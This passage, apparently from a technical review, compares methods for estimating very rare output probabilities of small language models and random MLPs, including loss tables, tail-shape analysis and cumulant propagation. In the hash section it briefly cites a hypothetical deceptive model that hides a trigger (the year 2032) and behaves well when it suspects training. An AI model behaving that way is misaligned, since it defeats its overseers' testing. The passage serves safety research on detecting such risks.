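| 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,500 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,500 | 740 | 590 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 360 | 400 | 350 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 80 | 90 | 50 |

As with the overall averages, a typical token's error is smaller. The loss at α = 2 can distinguish overestimates from underestimates, unlike the loss at α = 1.5. In 16 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, QLD's average loss at α = 2 was between 3.1 and 6.2. A single estimate 1,000 times too low among the 256 tokens would have added nearly 4 to the average, so these combinations can include very few serious underestimates. If they included none, the estimates would be between 60 and 1,300 times too high on a geometric average.

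Some of these overestimates are large enough to detect from the recorded activations. For example, one token on the one-layer model might have a true probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, near the middle of the most common group. An estimate 80 times too high predicts about 12 wins among the 65,536 real activations, but the expected number is 0.14. QLD could cap its estimates at the upper limit consistent with the real activations, which is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ when they contain no wins. This would reduce the overestimate for this token from a factor of 80 to about 21. The cap would do little for the rarest tokens, because even an estimate 5,000 times too high is usually below it.

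### Where the estimates are too low

The other eight combinations have higher losses at α = 2, and a few are very large. A zero estimate adds so much to the loss at this setting that even one could be responsible. The last column of the table shows how common a token would have to be for its zero estimate alone to account for the whole loss.

| Model and distribution | Average loss at α = 2 | Number of tokens | True probability of the single token |
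|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, hex | 14,600 | 159 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 layers, hex | 6,750 | 135 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 layers, icl | 799 | 256 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 layers, camel | 645 | 256 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

Parulekar and Liu say that QLD avoids zero estimates, but this can't be quite right for hex. QLD's smallest positive estimate is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a token with a positive estimate can add at most about 43,000 to the total loss. The total for hex on the two-layer model is about 2.3 million. If no estimates were zero, at least 54 of the 159 tokens would each need to add nearly that maximum.

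The scatterplots are still compatible with these losses. Each token is one point, so a few points at the bottom hardly affect the impression of a general upward shift, but they can account for nearly all of the average loss at α = 2.

QLD can return zero even when a and b are independent. If a token with probability 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ has one dominant rival, QLD does no better than naive sampling and returns zero about 95% of the time. A larger batch would help to show whether zeros come from scarce wins or from dependence. If wins are scarce, the estimates should become accurate as the batch grows, but dependence like that in the example with random signs would leave them far too low.

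### What could cause the dependence

Neither paper traces the dependence to anything the models compute, so the explanations here are conjectures. QLD would overestimate if the inputs that favour the target also have the strongest competition. When the context clearly calls for a certain type of word, the target's logit may be high, but so may those of similar words, one of which usually has the highest logit. When the context is vague, the competition may be weak, but the target's logit isn't high either. QLD can combine a large a from a clear context with the weak competition from a vague one. Whitening removes any tendency for the competition to rise in proportion to a, but not an increase that occurs only at extreme values of a.

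The recorded activations allow a partial test of independence. For each remainder b, QLD already calculates the lowest value of a that would make the target win. If a and b are independent, these thresholds should have the same distribution for the 655 inputs with the largest a as for the rest. Higher thresholds among those 655 would indicate that other tokens compete more strongly with the target when a is large. The test would miss dependence that appears only on much rarer inputs.

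The overestimates may be worst for the rarest tokens partly because dependence helps make those tokens rare. Suppose two tokens both have p* = 10⁻⁵. If a and b are nearly independent for one of them, its true probability is also about 10⁻⁵. If large values of a mostly coincide with unsuitable remainders for the other, its true probability might be 10⁻⁹. Sorting tokens by true probability then puts the largest overestimates in the rarest group, even if the strength of the dependence is unrelated to p*.

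The estimates would be too low if some inputs push the activation far from its mean in many directions at once. Repetition might do this on hex, where random strings sometimes repeat a sequence of tokens by chance. Transformers with at least two layers can learn to recognize a repeated sequence and continue it, which could change many logits together. This would fit the losses at α = 2, since hex scored only 27 on the one-layer model. But the zeros discussed above could also explain those losses, and three models are too few to tell. Parulekar and Liu's estimator also had its worst underestimates on hex, which they attribute partly to extreme values that occur together.

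### Would a different split help?

Splitting activations into more than two parts would produce more artificial samples, but the plateau suggests that QLD isn't limited by a shortage of samples. More parts could also add bias. With one part per whitened coordinate, QLD would treat all 512 coordinates as independent and lose the relationships within each remainder.

Two parts with many dimensions each, such as 256 and 256, are more promising. QLD could then put directions that depend on each other in the same part, where recombination preserves their relationship. Correlations between the squares of the whitened coordinates could help find these directions. They would reveal dependence like that in the random-sign example if it were common enough to appear in the batch. Independent component analysis goes further by searching for directions that are as close to independent as possible. Neither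 approach guarantees independence on the rare inputs that matter most.

The fast counting method doesn't work with splits like this, so QLD would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ additions per target token. That is about 60 times the computation that Parulekar and Liu measured for QLD, but less than a tenth of the roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ operations that their own estimator uses. On models this small, the extra computation is therefore not a strong reason to rule out other splits, which Wu suggests as future work.

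Alternatively, QLD could combine a and b only when they come from similar inputs, such as icl inputs that end with the same letter. This would remove any dependence that comes from differences between letters, but it would leave far fewer pairs. With 26 equally likely letters, the smallest positive estimate would rise from 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is above the probabilities of the rarest targets. Smaller groups would reduce the bias further but limit the method to more common tokens, and with one input per group the method would be the same as naive sampling.

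## Gaussian tails and heavier tails

An estimator needs a formula for the tail to extrapolate beyond the recorded values, which QLD cannot do. The usual choice is a Gaussian, which makes values a few standard deviations beyond the recorded ones practically impossible. If real activations reach such values more often than a Gaussian predicts, the fit will tend to underestimate the probability of rare outputs. Parulekar and Liu therefore built their estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), on the Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails.

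### The Student-t distribution

The Student-t distribution is symmetric and bell-shaped, like a Gaussian. Its density at x is proportional to

(1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2),

where the parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy the tails are. Far from the centre the density falls as a power of x, much more slowly than a Gaussian's. As ν grows, the distribution approaches a standard Gaussian.

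One way to draw a Student-t value is to draw a standard Gaussian value and divide it by √(V/ν), where V is the sum of the squares of ν other independent standard Gaussian values. The result can be very large when V is small. In effect, the Student-t is a Gaussian whose standard deviation varies at random from one draw to the next.

The table gives the probability of exceeding 5 in two cases. The last column is for the sum of 512 independent values divided by √512, which has the same variance as a single value. This scaled sum represents an activation's component along a direction that weights all 512 coordinates equally.

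| Degrees of freedom | Variance | One value exceeds 5 | Scaled sum of 512 values exceeds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7.7 × 10⁻³ | About 3 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | About 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 1.25 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | About 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

With 5 degrees of freedom, a single value exceeds 5 about 7,000 times as often as a Gaussian value. For the sum, the ratio is only about 200, because adding many independent values brings the distribution closer to a Gaussian. Nearly all of that factor of 200 comes from the larger variance, since a Gaussian with variance 1.67 would exceed 5 with probability 5.4 × 10⁻⁵.

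### Large values that hardly vary

Parulekar and Liu motivate the heavier tail partly with earlier reports of outliers in language model activations. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) described outlier features, which are entries of the activation vector that are large for many tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) described rarer and larger outliers. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value averaged 2,557, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. These massive activations occurred in only two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. None of them were in the 10 dimensions that met the *LLM.int8()* definition of an outlier feature.

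However, massive activations are not the kind of heavy tail that matters for estimating a rare output, because they vary little between texts. The value that averaged 2,557 had a standard deviation of only 141 across 100 texts, and whitening subtracts the mean. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, the model's mean accuracy on five tasks was 68.94%, compared with 68.95% before. Setting them to zero cut it to 36.75%. Massive activations also shrink in the last few layers and mostly occur early in the text, whereas GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS all use the last token's activation after the last layer.

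Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, later traced massive activations to a single channel in the input to one feed-forward block. This explains how the large values arise, but not how often a final activation is far from its mean.

Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the uneven variances in their three models support whitening but do not establish a Student-t shape. To get the tail of the fit right, we need to know how often the activation's component along a given direction is many standard deviations from its mean.

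### The shape of activations across inputs

A common measure of tail weight is excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a standardized variable, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and 6 for a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom. *ICA Lens* (2026) measured it for activations of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The activations were close to Gaussian along random directions but had much higher excess kurtosis along directions found by independent component analysis, which looks for non-Gaussian directions.

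The near-Gaussian result for random directions is weak evidence for a Gaussian fit, because a random direction mixes hundreds of coordinates, which hides non-Gaussian structure. Whether a target token has the highest logit depends on directions from the unembedding matrix, which are learned, so activations along them may be distributed differently. *ICA Lens* also normalized each activation separately, which could hide that some activations have unusually large norms.

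Other recent measurements point in different directions, partly because they measure different things:

- *Expected Attention* (2025) found that hidden states entering the feed-forward blocks were approximately Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers.
- *RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B failed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for normality, although it lists six layers as passing, which would leave 26. One failing layer had two peaks. The test looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it mostly detects differences in the middle and says little about events of probability 10⁻⁷.
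- *Sliding Networks* (2026) found an excess kurtosis of about −0.1 for the activations leaving the first block of a trained model, against about 55 for an intermediate variable inside that block. It measured the spread of the 768 entries within one vector. A vector's entries can look Gaussian even if each entry has heavy tails from one input to the next.

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) argues that residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, carry non-Gaussian structure forward, while networks without them average it out at each mixing step. This gives a theoretical reason to expect some of that structure to survive to the last layer.

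None of these studies shows that final activations follow a Student-t distribution, or tests any distribution at probabilities near 10⁻⁹. Kurtosis can't show how the tails behave at such low probabilities either. If one input in 10 million were 20 standard deviations from the mean in some direction, these inputs would add only 0.016 to the excess kurtosis, but they could account for all of a rare token's probability.

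Researchers have also fitted much richer distributions to activations. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a mixture of many low-dimensional Gaussians, each covering its own region of activation space. Such a mixture could represent the groups of inputs that a single Gaussian fits poorly. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on a billion activations. Both papers aim to interpret and steer models, and a distribution that fits well enough for those purposes may still be inaccurate in the tail.

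### How GA-AMLS works

GA-AMLS adapts adaptive multilevel splitting, an existing method for simulating rare events. It breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. For a given target token, the steps are:

1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs, record each activation just before LayerNorm, and whiten the activations.
2. Model the whitened activation as 512 independent Student-t values with 5 degrees of freedom and scale 1. The recorded activations determine only the mean and covariance used in whitening.
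3. Define a score for any point in the whitened space. Undo the whitening, apply LayerNorm and the unembedding, and subtract the highest logit among the other tokens from the target's logit. The target wins when the score is above zero.
4. Draw 2,000 of the recorded activations as starting points, called particles.
5. Set a threshold at the 0.6 quantile of the particles' scores, so that about 40% of them survive. Record the exact share, and replace the discarded particles with copies of survivors.
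6. Move every particle at random for 900 steps, rejecting any move that takes its score below the threshold. This separates the copies from each other.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6, raising the threshold each time until it reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the recorded shares.

For example, if 40% of the particles survive each of 17 stages and 60% of them clear the final threshold of zero, the estimate is 0.4¹⁷ × 0.6, or about 10⁻⁷. Estimates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ take roughly 13 to 23 stages.

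The moves in step 6 use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. Each proposal combines a random jump with a small push towards higher density, and an acceptance rule keeps the particles distributed according to the fitted model above the current threshold. The push follows the gradient of the fitted density rather than that of the target's score, so it leads back towards typical activations. Only the rising thresholds drive the particles towards the acceptance region. For the Student-t, the push on a coordinate with value u is proportional to −6u/(5 + u²), compared with −u for a Gaussian, so at u = 5 it is a fifth as strong.

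With perfect mixing, multilevel splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the probability under the fitted distribution. With 2,000 particles and 18 stages, the random error should be about 12%, and Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs varied by about that much. Any large error must therefore come from the fitted distribution or from particles that fail to explore the region above a threshold.

GA-AMLS also assumes more independence than QLD. It treats all 512 whitened coordinates as independent, which Parulekar and Liu acknowledge as a limitation, whereas QLD keeps each remainder whole.

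Rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so any matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ gives the same fitted Gaussian. With independent Student-t values, the choice of coordinates also matters, because rotation changes their joint distribution. In the table, the value along one coordinate exceeds 5 about 35 times as often as the value along a direction that mixes all 512 coordinates equally. The published algorithm requires only that AAᵀ = Σ, so two valid choices of A can give the same token different estimates.

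### How GA-AMLS scored

The table compares GA-AMLS and QLD without a fitted correction, using the average Shifted-Power Bregman loss. This loss is nearly symmetric at α = 1.5 and penalizes underestimates much more heavily than overestimates at α = 2.

| Model | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
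| 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, losing only on hex and english for the two- and four-layer models. The two methods' average scores on the two-layer model were nearly tied because of hex, where GA-AMLS scored 273 and QLD 66 (lower is better). On the other seven distributions for that model, GA-AMLS averaged 19 and QLD 52.

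At α = 2, QLD performed best in all 24 combinations. Its estimates are mostly too high, which this setting penalizes only lightly. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the truth on average, but they vary more from token to token, and some are far too low. The better estimator therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a risk than to raise a false alarm.

GA-AMLS is still inaccurate. Its losses at α = 1.5 match those of an estimator whose every estimate is off by a factor of about 110, 750 and 250 on the three models, respectively. A constant guess of 10⁻⁷ would have scored better on all three.

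GA-AMLS's advantage over QLD is concentrated among the rarest tokens. For tokens with true probabilities between 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ and 4.7 × 10⁻⁹, GA-AMLS's loss was about 18 on all three models, while QLD's was between 95 and 139. For tokens above 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, QLD did better on the two larger models, with losses of 15 and 10 compared with 89 and 31 for GA-AMLS. After removing the targets with the noisiest reference values, Parulekar and Liu no longer found a consistent advantage for GA-AMLS when all tokens counted equally.

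GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token. On the two-layer model, it takes about 408 seconds, so 256 tokens take 29 hours. Each estimate uses about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, enough to run the two-layer model on about 8.6 million inputs. The computation for 256 tokens would be enough for 2.2 billion model runs, half as many as Wu and Hilton used to measure the true probabilities. Counting wins over that many inputs would find about 220 for a token with probability 10⁻⁷. The comparison would favour GA-AMLS more on a large model, where each model run takes far more computation but the scoring step uses only the last layer.

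### Testing the weight of the tail

To see whether the heavy tail mattered, Parulekar and Liu varied the degrees of freedom on the two-layer model. They used 12 target tokens from each of three distributions (hex, colon and english), with one run per token, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. The results for hex were:

| Degrees of freedom | Share of hex estimates at least 1,000 times too low | Number of tokens |
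|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0 of 12 |
| 5 (the default) | 8% | 1 of 12 |
| 10 | 50% | 6 of 12 |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 92% | 11 of 12 |

The share barely changed on colon and english. On hex, the difference between 5 degrees of freedom and a Gaussian is far too large to be chance, even with 12 tokens, so the independent Gaussian model fails. The results for 3 and 5 degrees of freedom differ by a single token.

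The test counts only severe underestimates, so it can't show that a heavier tail is more accurate. An estimator that returned 0.01 for every token would get the best possible score, 0%. Parulekar and Liu describe 5 degrees of freedom as a tuned compromise. Their tuning on more common tokens is better evidence for the heavier tail because it used losses that also penalize overestimates. There, Gaussian versions had a median loss about five times as high as matching Student-t versions.

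Neither comparison separates the shape of the tail from the spread. Whitened activations have variance 1 in every direction, but the Student-t in the published algorithm has variance 1.67, so a typical draw has length 29, compared with 22.6 for a typical recorded activation. If the other settings also used scale 1, lowering the degrees of freedom from 10 to 3 raised the variance from 1.25 to 3. For a token whose acceptance region lies in a direction that mixes many coordinates, the extra spread would account for most of the increase in the estimate. A Gaussian with variance 1.67 would be a useful comparison. If it also avoided most of the severe underestimates on hex, the Student-t's improvement would come mainly from its wider spread.

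Parulekar and Liu also tested a multivariate Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom, in which all 512 coordinates share one random V. When V is small, all the coordinates tend to be large at once. This version reduced the share of severe underestimates on hex from 8% to 0%, while colon and english stayed at 0%.

The change on hex is again one token, and we would expect a change of that sign whether or not real activations have a shared tail. Under the multivariate version, the chance of exceeding 5 is 2.1 × 10⁻³ in every direction, so estimates rise for tokens that depend on many coordinates. The researchers' diagnostics suggest that slow mixing was not the main problem, because the particles' scores lost their correlation within tens of steps, far fewer than the 900 available. However, this check would not detect a separate part of the region that no particle had reached.

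One could test the recorded activations for a shared tail by computing the squared length of each whitened activation. The standard deviation of these squared lengths would be about 6% of their mean if the coordinates were independent Gaussians, about 13% if they were independent Student-t variables, and about 140% if they followed the multivariate Student-t. These differences would be obvious in 65,536 activations.

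*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) found that whitened embeddings from several image and vision-language models behave partly as if one random scale multiplied many coordinates. The shared scale accounted for most of the non-Gaussian shape in DINOv2 but less than half in a version of CLIP. The excess kurtosis of the affected coordinates was 0.45 and 1.37 in the two models, which matches Student-t distributions with about 17 and 8 degrees of freedom. Those tails are lighter than the one GA-AMLS assumes, but they come from different kinds of model.

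### Fitting only the extremes

Both GLD and GA-AMLS set the spread of the fitted distribution using all the recorded activations, nearly all of which are typical. Extreme value theory suggests fitting only the largest observations instead. Under broad conditions, the amounts by which a variable exceeds a high threshold follow approximately a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the shape of the rest. The probability of exceeding the threshold by more than y, given that the variable exceeds it at all, is then

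(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail and a negative ξ a tail that ends at a finite value. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compared the two approaches on a related problem. For each test query, they measured the elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's sampled response shows a certain behaviour, and converted it to the score −log(−log p). They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each of the ten highest scores. Extending the line predicts how high the scores will go among many more queries. Their baseline instead fitted a Gaussian to all the scores.

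One set of experiments used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The linear fit was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, and the Gaussian fit by 2.4. The Gaussian forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the linear fit.

The gap was much larger when they forecast how often a query's elicitation probability would exceed a fixed threshold. The line's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, while the Gaussian's was between 3.3 and 4.0. A modest error in how far the tail extends causes a very large error in the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold, which is also why GLD is so sensitive to σ.

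This second quantity is closer to Wu and Hilton's, but not the same. Jones and colleagues count the queries on which a behaviour is likely enough, for example those with an elicitation probability above 0.5, whereas Wu and Hilton count the inputs on which the target token has the highest logit. A token with a softmax probability above 0.5 always has the highest logit, but a token can also have the highest logit with a probability of 0.1. Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasts on at most 100,000 generated queries, so they could check frequencies only down to about 10⁻⁵, the upper end of Wu and Hilton's target range.

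The same idea could apply to GLD's recorded gaps. Among 65,536 inputs, the ten highest gaps cover probabilities down to about 10⁻⁵, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ requires extrapolating over four more powers of ten. If the gaps were exactly Gaussian, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of probability at the expected positions of those ten would give about 8 × 10⁻⁹. This is an overestimate because the logarithm of a Gaussian's tail probability curves downwards, but the error is modest by the standards of these methods.

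With so few points, the shape of the tail is the larger problem. If an exponential tail beyond the tenth-highest gap gives a probability of 10⁻⁹, then with the same σ, ξ = 0.1 gives 6 × 10⁻⁸ and ξ = −0.1 gives exactly zero. Estimates of ξ have a standard error of about 0.3 from ten gaps and 0.1 from a hundred, so the data can't distinguish these cases. Using more gaps reduces the standard error but includes less extreme values, where the theory may not apply. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns of false positives when researchers fit such tails to language model evaluations, and proposes checking the goodness of fit and whether the estimate of ξ stays stable as the threshold changes.

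## Cases where a modelled distribution should beat a search for inputs

An importance sampler needs at least one input that triggers the output, and for some models no search could find one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. They still favour activation extrapolation for this reason, even though it performed worse in their comparison.

### A model that computes a hash

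SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. The same input always gives the same string, but changing one character of the input alters about half of the bits in a way nobody can predict without running the function. Suppose we want the probability that a random input produces one particular string. Nobody knows a much faster way to find such an input than trying inputs one after another, which would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts, so an importance sampler would return zero. If we instead treat the hash as a random string, we estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸, without running the model.

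The accuracy of the 2⁻²⁵⁶ estimate depends on the input distribution. If the inputs are strings of 512 random bits, about 2²⁵⁶ inputs share each hash, and that number varies so little by chance that the estimate should be right to about 38 digits. If the distribution contains only a million equally likely inputs, nearly every hash has a probability of zero and the rest have a probability of one in a million. The estimate is then right only on average over all possible hashes.

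Wu and Hilton's benchmark could not have included an output as rare as a full hash, because ordinary sampling with enough compute had to find triggers for every target token. When the samplers estimated zero on the benchmark, it was because their budget was limited, and their win there is weak evidence about outputs that no feasible search can trigger.

### What would have to hold of a trained model

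Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to look random, and decades of attacks have found no usable pattern in its full version. Training a language model, by contrast, rewards weights that pick up regularities. The argument therefore carries over only if the model meets several conditions.

The trigger has to be hard to find even with access to the weights and gradients. This is plausible for the deceptive model in Hilton's talk, which waits for evidence that the year is 2032, if testers can't produce convincing evidence. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that such a model might deliberately behave well whenever it suspects it is in training.

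The rare event also has to break down into more common conditions whose relationship is known. The same post describes a hypothetical detector that flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once. If the action is extreme in each direction on one input in 100, independently of the others, the probability of a flag is 10⁻⁴⁰. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses three independent conditions that each hold on one input in a million. All three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸, and according to the post, estimating this takes about three million samples instead of 10¹⁸.

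Three million samples would give only a very rough estimate, since each condition appears on average once per million inputs. Measuring each one to within about 10% takes around 100 million inputs, which is still ten billion times fewer than 10¹⁸. The larger risk is the independence assumption. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. SHA-256's design gives us good reason to assume independence, but for a trained model we would have to establish it from the weights.

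Finally, the separate conditions must be visible on ordinary inputs in the activations that the estimator uses. Suppose a model behaves normally except that it outputs the target token when the hash of its input begins with 30 zero bits. This happens with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is almost within the benchmark's range. The model computes these 30 bits internally, and each is zero on half of all inputs. An estimator that used those activations and treated the bits as independent would get the right answer.

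By the last layer, those 30 bits may have been reduced to a single signal that is off for all 65,536 sampled inputs. GLD and QLD would then fit the ordinary variation in the final activations, and their estimates would be unrelated to the hash. The SHA-256 example therefore supports modelling what happens inside the network, but it only weakly supports the two estimators that Wu and Hilton tested.

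### Carrying a distribution through the layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest evidence so far that modelling each layer can work. (Wilson Wu is a different person from Gabriel Wu, who wrote the 2024 paper with Hilton.) The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each hidden layer multiplies a vector of n numbers by an n × n weight matrix and then applies a function to each entry, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, the inputs are Gaussian, and the goal is to estimate the average output of one particular network without running it on any input.

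Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, both of single activations and of groups of two or three. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The method works as follows:

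1. Choose the highest order K to track, and start from the known cumulants of the Gaussian inputs.
2. At each weight matrix W, update the cumulants. This step adds no error of its own. The mean μ becomes Wμ, the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and higher orders follow the same pattern with more copies of W.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the new cumulants from the old ones with a series expansion that starts from a Gaussian with the tracked mean and variance.
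4. Repeat until the output, and return the mean.

For example, suppose two neurons have Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. After the ReLU, each has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The method estimates the covariance of their outputs by multiplying the input covariance by the probability that each neuron is active, which gives 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. The exact value is 0.0258. If a neuron in the next layer receives twice the first output minus the second, its input has mean 0.399 and variance 1.60. A Gaussian with that mean and variance exceeds 3 with probability 2.0%, but the true probability is 4.7% because ReLU outputs are skewed. Including the third-order cumulants raises the estimate to 4.8%.

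Tracking higher orders takes more computation. A layer of width 256 has 65,536 second-order cumulants, 16.8 million third-order and 4.3 billion fourth-order, counting repeats. For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues reduce the computation by a factor of about n by storing the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form.

### How well it worked

For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that their method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling as the width n grows. In their experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling at K = 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. But the method often takes longer to run than sampling, which Wu and colleagues attribute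 mostly to unoptimized code.

One experiment on rare events replaced the last ReLU of a four-layer network with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean output is then the probability of crossing the threshold. The experiment used K = 3 and compared the method with sampling that used a similar amount of compute, which allowed 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is of little use for probabilities well below 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

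At probabilities around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, 100 times lower than 1/5,695, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%. Its error stayed lower than that of every alternative until the probabilities were around 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695. Relative error penalizes severe underestimates less than the losses in the language model benchmark do. A guess of zero has an error of 100%, and an estimate 1,000 times too low has almost the same error. At the lowest probabilities in this range, cumulant propagation was only somewhat better than guessing zero.

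One of the alternatives, which was close to GLD, used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the threshold's input and then assumed a Gaussian. It beat plain sampling on rare events but lost to cumulant propagation. Calculating the mean and variance from the weights gave similar results, so most of the error came from the Gaussian assumption and not from sampling noise.

Another method, which came second, also estimated the third-order cumulant from samples. Noise is a more serious problem for it. With 5,695 samples, the estimated skewness (the third-order cumulant in standard units) typically varies by about 0.03 by chance. At a threshold five standard deviations above the mean, this changes the estimated probability by about two-thirds of its Gaussian value. Calculating the cumulant from the weights avoids this noise.

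Wu and colleagues did not compare their method with importance sampling, so their result doesn't show that a modelled distribution beats a search. A search may also be fairly easy in this setting, because the inputs are continuous, the networks have only a few layers, and nobody has hidden a trigger in them. One could shift the Gaussian inputs in a direction that raises the threshold's input and reweight the results.

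### Assumptions from weights and assumptions from samples

The estimators differ in where they get their information:

| Method | Measured on sampled inputs | Calculated from the weights | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLD | Mean and standard deviation of the gap | Nothing | The gap is Gaussian |
| QLD | The recorded values of both parts | The acceptance region | The parts are independent |
| GA-AMLS | Mean and covariance of the activations | The target's margin at any point | Whitened coordinates are independent and heavy-tailed |
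| Cumulant propagation | Nothing | Cumulants up to a chosen order | The remaining cumulants are negligible |

The assumption in the last row is much easier to justify for random networks. Each number entering a layer is a sum of many terms, and random weights don't tend to pick out terms that are extreme together, so the sum is close to Gaussian and gets closer as the network gets wider. The calculation also starts from exact values because the network's inputs are Gaussian. Wu and colleagues found that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, as their theory predicts.

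Training can create relationships that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose X and Y are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a third variable is their product XY. All three means and all three covariances are zero, so a method with K = 2 can't distinguish these variables from three independent ones. If they were independent, all three would equal −1 on one input in eight. In fact they never do, because XY is 1 when X and Y are both −1. Tracking third-order cumulants would reveal this relationship, but not a similar one among four variables.

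The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that specific higher-order deviations can become much more important in a trained network. There are too many to track them all, so the post suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which ones matter and updating it at every training step. ARC has not yet shown that this works. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation always exists, although it might be as large as the network and unreadable to humans.

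Transformers are harder to model than MLPs because attention multiplies activations together and LayerNorm divides by their spread, whereas an MLP only takes weighted sums and applies a function to each entry. The distribution of text, which is made of discrete tokens, is also much further from Gaussian than the inputs in these experiments.

Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to do better on random networks with eight hidden layers, with at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds. It says that ARC's methods break down as depth grows and that trained networks are challenging "even for tiny models".

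### Training on the estimate

Wu and Hilton's other reason for pursuing these methods is that developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. Adversarial training, the usual approach, needs inputs that trigger the output, and an importance sampler can guide training only through the triggers it finds. A smooth estimate calculated from a modelled distribution has a gradient even when nobody has found a trigger. (QLD would need modification, because its estimate is a count, which small changes to the weights usually leave unchanged.)

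Two small experiments show that training on such estimates is possible, though neither tried to remove a rare behaviour. Wu and colleagues trained an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random MLP of width 16. Training on cumulant estimates worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that random sampling errors may cancel over many training steps, while the bias in a calculated estimate does not. Wu's thesis reports that training small classifiers on an estimate of their accuracy often gave higher accuracy than training on cross-entropy, the standard loss.

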